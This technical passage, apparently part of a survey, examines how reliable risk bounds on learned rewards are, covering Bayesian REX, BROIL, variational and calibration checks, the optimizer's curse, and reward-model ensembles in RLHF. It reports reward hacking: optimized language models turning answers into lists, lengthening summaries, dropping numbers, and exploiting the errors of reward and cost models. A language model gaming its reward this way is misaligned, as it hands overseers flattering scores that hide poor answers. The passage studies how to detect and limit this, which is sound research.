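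The ensemble's bound falls for almost any policy whose games last a long time, so its success with the idle player is less impressive than it looks. In Beam Rider, the best of the four agents has the lowest bound of the four, and two much stronger policies, which scored over 5,000 points, have bounds below −2,000. Brown and colleagues count Space Invaders among the ensemble's good results, but the two highest-scoring policies in that game have lower bounds than the idle player.

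Part of the problem is that these percentiles don't measure the VaR of expected return. Both baselines pool the predictions for 100 runs, so luck within the game widens the distribution along with uncertainty about the reward. The researchers also subtracted each network's average prediction for agent A from all of that network's predictions, which makes agent A's average zero under every network. Its bound of −119.5 in Beam Rider therefore reflects variation between runs, not uncertainty about how good agent A is on average.

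Dropout's failures arise because a mask can remove some of the terms $w_j \Phi_j$ that make up a policy's return, but cannot change the sign of a weight. If every feature contributes a little reward for idling, the total is positive under every mask, whereas it can be negative under a posterior sample. With 64 equal contributions, the 5th percentile is about 79 per cent of the mean, however many preferences the network has learned from. For the idle player in Enduro, it is 78 per cent. Brown and colleagues cite a related criticism by Osband (2016), that the dropout distribution does not narrow around the truth as data accumulate.

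The comparison isn't entirely fair to the baselines. The dropout network did not train on the extra tasks that gave Bayesian REX its features, so the results also reflect its worse features. The idle run in Breakout lasts 99,994 steps in the comparison but 7,000 in the main Bayesian REX results, which makes idling look more extreme under the baselines.

### Reweighting the samples

When $Q$ is wrong but still produces samples in the tail, the simplest repair is importance sampling, which weights each sample in proportion to $P/Q$. This requires only the likelihood and the prior, since the unknown constant cancels. In the route example, the samples with costs 1, 3 and 20 get weights of 1, 0.83 and 2.5. Among 1,000 samples, the 40 with a cost of 20 now count as 100, so the CVaR returns to about −23, though the estimate is noisier than it would be with 100 such samples.

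Brown and colleagues' linear program for BROIL already allows a separate probability for each reward sample, so it needs no change to use reweighted samples. For Bayesian REX, computing each weight takes 12 dot products. For demonstrations, it requires solving the task once per sample, but these solves can run in parallel, unlike the steps of a single MCMC chain.

A few samples may have such large weights that they determine the whole estimate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of tails, to the largest weights and replaces them with the values expected from that distribution. The fitted shape parameter, $\hat k$, measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) use $\hat k$ to test the variational approximation. They consider the approximation close when $\hat k$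 is below 0.5, imperfect but usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7.

The test can detect a poor fit even after the optimizer has stopped. In a regression with 100 coefficients, $\hat k$ was 4.4 when the optimizer stopped at the software's default tolerance, and 0.61 when it ran until it had almost stopped improving. On gene data from 72 leukaemia patients, the fit took minutes and MCMC took hours, but the fit's $\hat k$ was 9.8.

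However, the test can fail to detect that a fit has missed part of the posterior, which is a serious problem for a tail risk. Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with two separate peaks, holding 80 and 20 per cent of the probability, and a normal fit that covers only one. Every sample from the fit has practically the same weight, so $k$ is 0, an excellent score. The same happens if a fit drops the worst 5 per cent of reward functions, because all the remaining samples get a weight of 0.95. Yao and colleagues add that in a problem with many parameters, a missing peak usually disturbs the rest of the fit enough to raise $\hat k$, as it did with the leukaemia data.

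*Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) did not find $\hat k$ effective for judging its fits, at least for point estimates of supernova distance. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) uses the 0.7 threshold on $\hat k$ during fitting to decide which parts of an approximation are already close enough.

Huggins and colleagues explain some of the disagreement. In a regression with two strongly correlated coefficients, a mean-field fit had a $\hat k$ of only 0.34, even though its covariance error was 0.72, compared with 0.93 for the posterior's own spread. Reweighting reduced the error to 0.11. A low $\hat k$ therefore indicates that reweighting will work, not that the unweighted samples are accurate, so anyone who relies on the test should also use the weights.

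They propose a different check that bounds the error itself. They use two standard quantities from variational inference to compute an upper limit on a divergence $D_2$, where $\exp(D_2)$ is the average of $(P/Q)^2$ over $Q$. The total variation distance is at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\exp(D_2) - 1}$, which gives the missing $e$. For a 0.95-VaR, $e$ is below 0.05 if $D_2$ is below about 0.01.

Their best regression fit, which allowed for the correlation, had a limit of 0.006. That gives $e \le 0.039$, so the approximate 0.989-VaR is a safe value for the true 0.95-VaR. Their best fit to a model of test coaching in eight schools had a limit of 1.6, which gives $e \le 0.99$ and guarantees nothing.

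Huggins and colleagues also convert $D_2$ into a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two posteriors. With a linear reward, multiplying this bound by the length of $\mu_\pi$ bounds the distance between the two return distributions, and dividing the result by $1-\alpha$ bounds the error in CVaR. These bounds are rigorous but far too loose for tail risk. For the best regression fit, the bound on the distance between the posteriors was 0.39, although the actual errors in the mean and standard deviations were about 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.95$, 0.39 would become a margin of 7.8 for a policy with $\mu_\pi$ of length 1, whose returns range only from −1 to 1 if the weights also have length 1.

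In practice, the $D_2$ check has the same blind spot as $\hat k$, because it relies on two quantities estimated from samples of the fitted distributions. If a fit misses 5 per cent of the posterior, both estimates fall by the same amount and the computed limit is zero. Huggins and colleagues reduce the risk by fitting a distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution and choosing an objective that penalizes missing probability more strongly.

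A more direct way to keep the tail is to give more weight in the fit to errors that matter for the policy. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani proposed this approach, called loss-calibrated inference, in 2011. Adapted to the shortcut, it fits $Q$ to the posterior multiplied by 1 plus the policy loss. The losses are 0, 0 and 15, so the target gives the cost of 20 a probability of 0.64, up from 0.10. Dropping that cost now adds 1.02 nats to the divergence instead of 0.105. Reweighting after the fit restores the correct probabilities.

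The drawback is that the target distribution depends on the policy. A distribution fitted for the shortcut may produce few samples that matter for another route, so comparing many policies means fitting many distributions. The procedure also has to find the reward functions under which a policy does badly before it can emphasize them.

### Rehearsing with simulated people

Tests that do not start from the approximation's own samples are the most reliable way to detect a region that the approximate posterior misses. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes one such test, which draws true values from the prior, simulates data from them, and ranks each true value among the resulting posterior samples. Because the true rewards come from the prior, some of them will lie in any region that the approximation tends to drop.

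The main point of *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) is that the outcome of the check depends on which quantities the tester ranks. The paper also stresses that the check measures errors without removing them. An approximation might give every weight the right distribution but miss the correlations between weights. Ranking the weights one at a time would not reveal this error, even though the returns of some policies would have the wrong spread. For a bound on policy loss, the obvious quantity to test is the loss itself, together with how often it exceeds the reported VaR.

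*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that this test is computationally demanding because it repeats the whole inference many times. With 200 simulated people, a correct 0.95-VaR should fail for about ten, and a method that fails twice as often will fail for about 20. Bayesian REX takes five minutes a run, so it could complete the test in about 17 hours on a laptop. With a sampler that solves the task at every step, the test is feasible only on small grids. Brown and Niekum ran a similar test on 200 random grids.

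Passing on average does not show that the computation worked for the demonstrations at hand. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by simulating from the posterior given the observed data instead of from the prior. For a robot, every simulated person would then be someone who might plausibly have given the demonstrations it saw. This makes the test more relevant, but it again can't detect that the approximation has dropped a reward function, because that function will never be among the simulated truths. The two versions are best used together.

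The tester can also use simulated people to correct the bound, by a method called conformal prediction. For each of 200 simulated people, the tester records the true loss minus the reported bound, then adds the 191st smallest difference to every future bound. If real people resemble the simulated ones, as they will when the human model and prior are correct, the true loss is at or below the corrected bound with probability at least 95 per cent, however poor the approximation.

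Suppose an approximation leaves out the possibility that the cost is 20 and reports a bound of zero for the shortcut. The difference is 15 for about 20 of the 200 simulated people and zero for the others, so the margin is 15, and adding it to the bound reveals the danger again. But everyone gets the same margin, including people whose demonstrations have almost ruled out a high cost. This correction makes a crude approximation safe only on average over the prior and the demonstrations, and the result may be too cautious to use.

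Several papers from 2026 apply related checks to learned rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares its approximation with MCMC, which can reveal a region the approximation dropped if the chains reach it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses intervals that resemble those of the conformal method. Yao et al. and Huggins et al. instead tested their diagnostics on ordinary statistical models such as regressions.

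The calibration checks in *RewardUQ* and in Zhou and Biyik's work cover only predicted preferences, which is not enough to bound a policy's return because small reward errors add up over a run. An error of 0.01 in the reward for one idle step would hardly affect a comparison between two short clips. Over the 99,994 steps that the idle player survives in Seaquest, it adds up to about 1,000, more than the bound of 842.5 that made idling look safe.

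## Does optimizing a policy against reward samples spoil the bound?

The confidence argument for the VaR bound assumes that the evaluation policy was chosen before the reward samples were drawn. BROIL violates this assumption by choosing the policy that scores best on the samples. If the samples make a policy look better than it is, BROIL is more likely to choose that policy, and its reported score will be too high because it is computed from the same samples.

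*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for decisions of any kind. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst has an unbiased estimate of each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that project should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 equally good projects the expected disappointment is 2.04, and with 100 it is 2.51. Real differences between the projects reduce it, but only slowly. For three projects whose values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the paper's original figure of 0.22.

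Operations researchers know the problem from sample average approximation, which replaces an expectation by an average over samples and then optimizes that average. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true objective and $\hat J(\pi)$ an estimate that is unbiased for each policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi \hat J(\pi)\big] \ \ge\ \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\pi)\big] = \max_\pi J(\pi),$$

which follows from Jensen's inequality, as *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) notes. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) reports that this bias shrinks as the sample grows and eventually vanishes, though often slowly. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) states that the probability of being too optimistic does not vanish. Both are right, because one result concerns the size of the overstatement and the other how often it occurs.

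### A hundred equally good routes

Suppose the floor has 100 shortcuts. Each crosses three white cells and one cell of a colour that no other route uses. Each colour's reward is independently −20 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so every shortcut returns −23 or −4 and has a CVaR of −23 at $\alpha = 0.90$. The detour still returns −8, so an agent that maximizes only CVaR should take it.

| Reward samples | Average estimated CVaR of a shortcut fixed in advance | Average estimated CVaR of the best-looking shortcut | True CVaR of either |
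|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −18.1 | −4.0 | −23 |
| 200 | −21.4 | −13.7 | −23 |
| 2,000 | −22.5 | −19.9 | −23 |

With 20 samples, about 12 of the 100 shortcuts have no sample in which their colour carries a penalty of 20. These shortcuts look perfectly safe, so the agent prefers one of them to the detour at every $\lambda$. With 200 samples, the agent correctly takes the detour if $\lambda$ is 0, but it still underestimates the risk of the best-looking shortcut by almost half the gap between −23 and −4.

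The VaR bound fails less badly. Suppose 100 policies have independent losses with the same continuous distribution, and the bound for each is the 962nd smallest of 1,000 sampled losses. Each bound holds with probability 95.7 per cent. The lowest holds only if all 100 do, which has probability $0.957^{100}$, or 1.2 per cent. But the lowest bound is on average at about the 94.4th percentile of the loss, slightly below the 95th percentile it should cover. With a million samples per policy, it would still fail almost every time, but by a negligible amount.

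If the designer lists the 100 policies in advance, dividing $\delta$ by 100 restores the guarantee and moves the bound only to roughly the 972nd loss. But BROIL searches an infinite set of policies. With a linear reward, a policy's return under every sample depends only on its $p$ feature expectations, so standard results from learning theory can limit the error for all policies at once. The margin of error scales roughly as $\sqrt{p/N}$. For 64 features and 9,750 independent samples, $\sqrt{p/N}$ is about 0.08, which is larger than a 5 per cent tail.

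Real policies usually share most of their features, so their estimation errors rise and fall together. This makes the curse weaker than it is with 100 unrelated colours.

### What fresh samples repair

A better remedy is to fix the policy first and then test it on a new set of reward samples. The original confidence argument applies to the new set because the policy was chosen without it. In the 20-sample example, a new set of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including the high cost for the chosen route.

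*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) calls sample splitting and cross-validation the gold standard, but looks for an alternative that does not set aside data for testing. Reward samples are easier to spare than data, since drawing more of them takes only computing time. The test samples should come from a separate MCMC chain. If the policy fails the test and the designer optimizes it again, the next test needs new samples.

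Fresh samples remove the effect of selection but not the ordinary error of a small sample. With 20 fresh samples, the estimated CVaR of the chosen shortcut still averages −18.1. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) similarly finds that even cross-validation can give a biased estimate of entropic risk, and adds a separate correction.

Apart from sampling error, the curse would not affect an exact posterior. Given the demonstrations, its bound holds with the stated probability for every policy, including one chosen by optimizing against the whole posterior. An incorrect posterior is the more serious problem.

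Suppose each of 100 colours has a 10 per cent chance of carrying a penalty of 20, but an approximation puts the chance at 2 per cent for half of them and 18 per cent for the other half. For a shortcut picked at random, these errors cancel on average. An optimizer choosing among the shortcuts will always pick one from the 2 per cent half. A million fresh samples from the same approximation will reproduce the 2 per cent figure and give a 0.95-VaR of −4, although the true value is −23. Having more policies to choose from makes this worse, because they are more likely to include one that the posterior badly overrates.

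The same applies to a missing feature or a wrong human model. If no reward sample penalizes wet floors, new samples won't either, and a search for high scores may lead the agent onto more wet floors.

### Reward ensembles for language models in 2023

Developers tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score a single answer. The developers then optimize the language model for a high score, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model. A simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score, which is the selection that Smith and Winkler warn about. Past some point, further optimization keeps raising the score but lowers the quality of the answers, which researchers call overoptimization.

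A full reward posterior is hard to compute for such models, so researchers often use a small ensemble of reward models instead. Two studies from 2023 shaped the debate, but they are now mainly of historical interest because their largest ensemble members had 3 billion parameters.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true quality. They used its preferences to train five smaller reward models on the same 46,000 prompts. In some tests they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

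With best-of-$n$ sampling up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules raised the final gold score well above the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

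Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed. When the labels were noisy and the language model was trained to maximize the mean score, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold during training. With the variance penalty, it grew by about 20 per cent. Optimizing the mean had pushed the language model towards answers that some reward models overrated.

Using a gold model in place of human judges makes these results easier to interpret, but also more favourable. Random label flips don't consistently favour one kind of answer, whereas human judges may share a preference for long or confident ones. The gold model's scores also defined quality, so they could not be wrong about it.

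Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but often disagreed about the answers that optimization selects. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs made different choices more than half the time.

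One of their measurements works like a test with fresh samples. They used one reward model to select the best of $n$ answers, then scored that answer with the others. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model scored it higher than models from different runs did. A new ensemble member that shares its pretraining with the optimized one therefore shares part of its error, so a test with that member gives too favorable a result.

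An ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models did better than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. For summaries of Reddit posts, the language model's best-of-$n$ answers beat those of the starting model 90 per cent of the time with the pretrained ensemble, 87.3 per cent with the fine-tuned one and 85.3 per cent with a single reward model. These win rates came from a larger reward model. Because it was trained on the same preferences, the researchers repeated the comparison with a different evaluator. Ensembles did better again, but the second evaluation showed more reward hacking.

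They then identified five reward hacks that persisted even with the pretrained ensemble. When they optimized for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to about 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When they optimized for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors easier to avoid. All the members had learned to reward the same habits, so disagreement among them did not reveal the hacks. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

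They also point out that the lowest score in an ensemble can depend on arbitrary constants. Preferences between two answers to the same prompt do not change if the reward model adds a constant to both scores, so each ensemble member can add a different constant for each prompt. They fix this by pushing the sum of the two scores towards zero during training. Baseline regret avoids the same problem in BROIL.

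### Bayesian, pessimistic and risk-averse training since 2025

Recent methods go further than five random seeds, but they protect against different things.

| Approach | Uncertainty it covers | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior over the reward model's last layer | Limited preference data | The true reward, if it is linear in the fixed features |
| Minimum or variance penalty over an ensemble | Differences between training runs | The learned rewards |
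| Adversarial training of the reward model | Limited preference data | The true reward, if the data cover the policy |
| CVaR over a language model's answers | Chance in which answer comes out | One learned reward |
| Safety test on held-out prompts | Limited number of test prompts | One learned cost |

**Bayesian reward models.** The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the most probable weights, with a spread that depends on how sharply the posterior falls off there. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to the last layer of a trained reward model, about 512 parameters, and uses the uncertainty to choose which questions to ask people. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) fits a variational posterior over reward weights as part of an audit of what a language model appears to be optimizing. According to *Bayesian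 Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), earlier work found that using such uncertainty can reduce overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling. But a last-layer posterior treats the rest of the network as exact, so if the frozen features cannot distinguish a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, no reward function sampled from the posterior can either.

**Pessimistic scores.** *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the usual ways of combining an ensemble from one formula, the entropic risk of the reward $r$ of an answer:

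$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa r}\big].$$

The formula approaches the mean as $\kappa$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $\kappa$ grows. If the reward is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the formula gives exactly $m - \kappa s^2/2$, the variance penalty. The paper proposes setting $\kappa$ to 1 divided by the weight of the KL penalty, which leaves one fewer number to tune.

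The normal approximation can penalize an answer too heavily. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1. At $\kappa = 5$, the exact formula yields −0.68 and the variance penalty yields −1.18, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The paper still recommends the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. It acknowledges that the variance estimate itself has a relative error of about 71 per cent with five reward models.

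These rules apply caution to each answer separately, while BROIL applies it to a policy's average return under each reward sample. The average of the answers' lowest scores can be below the lowest average score from any one reward model, because the model that gives the lowest score may change from one answer to the next, but it can never be above it. Averaging the lowest scores therefore gives a valid lower bound on the language model's average score under every reward model in the ensemble, though not necessarily under reward functions outside it.

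**Pessimistic reward models.** *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds caution into a single reward model. The method adjusts a trained reward model so that the answers it would choose by best-of-$n$ sampling score low relative to those of a reference policy, while it still predicts the recorded preferences well. Scoring relative to a reference policy also avoids relying on the reward's arbitrary zero point.

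Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ sampling with this reward model does about as well, under the true reward, as with any other reward model whose chosen answers the dataset covers. This is a stronger kind of claim than a bound on learned scores, but it depends on coverage, and optimization tends to find answers unlike those in the data. In a summarization test, the share of summaries that beat a human-written one rose from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. The method also worked without a KL penalty, which they consider a crude form of caution because it rejects good policies for differing from the reference policy.

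**CVaR over answers.** *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) both concern training for CVaR, but the tail consists of a language model's worst-scoring outputs under a single reward model. This can reduce rare toxic answers that the reward model scores low. It doesn't protect against errors in the reward, because a language model that always gave the same overrated answer would have no low-scoring outputs to penalize.

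### The case for pessimism and its price

Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum is safe as long as at least one ensemble member does not overrate the answer. Suppose each of five members overrates a certain bad answer with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five overrate it is 0.24 per cent. If the errors have a common cause, that probability may be close to 30 per cent, and the other four members add almost no protection.

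Adding members has the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing against a combination of $n$ reward models approaches the result for the perfect reward at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The theorem treats the models as independent approximations of the perfect reward. If they all share an error of 0.5 and each has its own random error with a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared error of their average is $0.25 + 1/n$. Increasing $n$ from 5 to 100 lowers it from 0.45 to 0.26, but it can't fall below 0.25.

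The need to save memory and computation pushes developers towards ensembles whose members have more in common. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) lists these requirements as a drawback of ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes substitutes in which several small output layers share one network. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining, these output layers probably make many of the same mistakes.

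Pessimism also discards good answers. Suppose five reward models have independent errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for an unusual answer and 0.2 for a familiar one. The lowest of the five scores is on average 1.16 below the truth for the unusual answer and 0.23 below it for the familiar one. If the unusual answer is worth 0.8 and the familiar one 0, their lowest scores average −0.36 and −0.23, so the system tends to choose the worse answer. Similarly, in Breakout, a strict limit on VaR would have rejected the best player.

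Experimental results are mixed on whether the protection is worth this drawback. Coste and colleagues found that caution clearly helped when the labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean usually performed best or nearly best and that the minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules were slightly better for summaries with smaller reward models. The difference is plausible, because caution helps most when the reward models differ for accidental reasons such as noisy labels or small size. A developer can reasonably use a variance penalty as a training aid in those cases, but its success there doesn't justify treating the penalized score as a lower bound on true quality.

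### Testing the final model on held-out data

The algorithm of Chittepu and colleagues tests the finished language model on prompts set aside before training. It can return an unsafe model only if the upper confidence bound from these prompts falls below the true average cost. Because the model is fixed before the test, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, even if the optimizer's curse made the model look too safe during training.

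Optimization can still make a model fail that test. Chittepu and colleagues therefore use a wider margin during training, because training compares many versions of the model on the same data. Their training margin is the sum of four times the ordinary t-test margin for the current batch of prompts and twice the margin for the test set. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps adjusting the training after a failed test and reuses the same test prompts.

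The evidence agrees with the theory but is not a strong test of it. Even if the 30 trials had been independent, seeing no failures would give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent, barely under the permitted 10. The trials resampled the same data, so the evidence is weaker than that. In another experiment, the researchers lowered the permitted cost in steps. At the two strictest levels, Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final test, produced a model that exceeded the limit, while the new method did not, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

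The guarantee covers the learned cost and assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Training and testing use the same cost model, so a language model that learns to exploit the cost model's errors will pass on any number of held-out prompts. In a partly independent check, GPT-4 made 100 comparisons with Safe RLHF and judged the new model's answers less harmful in 46 and more harmful in 29.

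*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows how far a learned cost can be from actual harm. Human experts and two cost models assessed the same answers, and the paper concludes that the Safe RLHF cost model relied too much on alarming keywords. That model largely failed a benchmark of whether a model judges the meaning of a request, while the paper's own cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96. The developers of the higher-scoring model made this comparison, and Chittepu and colleagues trained their own cost model, so the size of the error may differ in their case.

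*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee that can be more useful. It controls the expected risk instead of bounding it with high probability. But it can make an unsafe model usable by rejecting some of its outputs, whereas the algorithm of Chittepu and colleagues can only accept or reject the whole model.

To bound harm itself, the final test must use information that the optimization did not. The simplest source is people's judgments of a random sample of the finished model's answers. If people find no harmful answer among 299, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that they would judge fewer than 1 per cent of the model's answers harmful. The same reasoning makes 299 the smallest number of reward samples that can bound a policy's loss at $\alpha = 0.99$. The bound on harmful answers holds however the developer trained the model and however wrong the reward model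 was. However, showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 judgments with none judged harmful, every retrained model needs a new set, and people will miss any harm that they cannot recognize in the answer.
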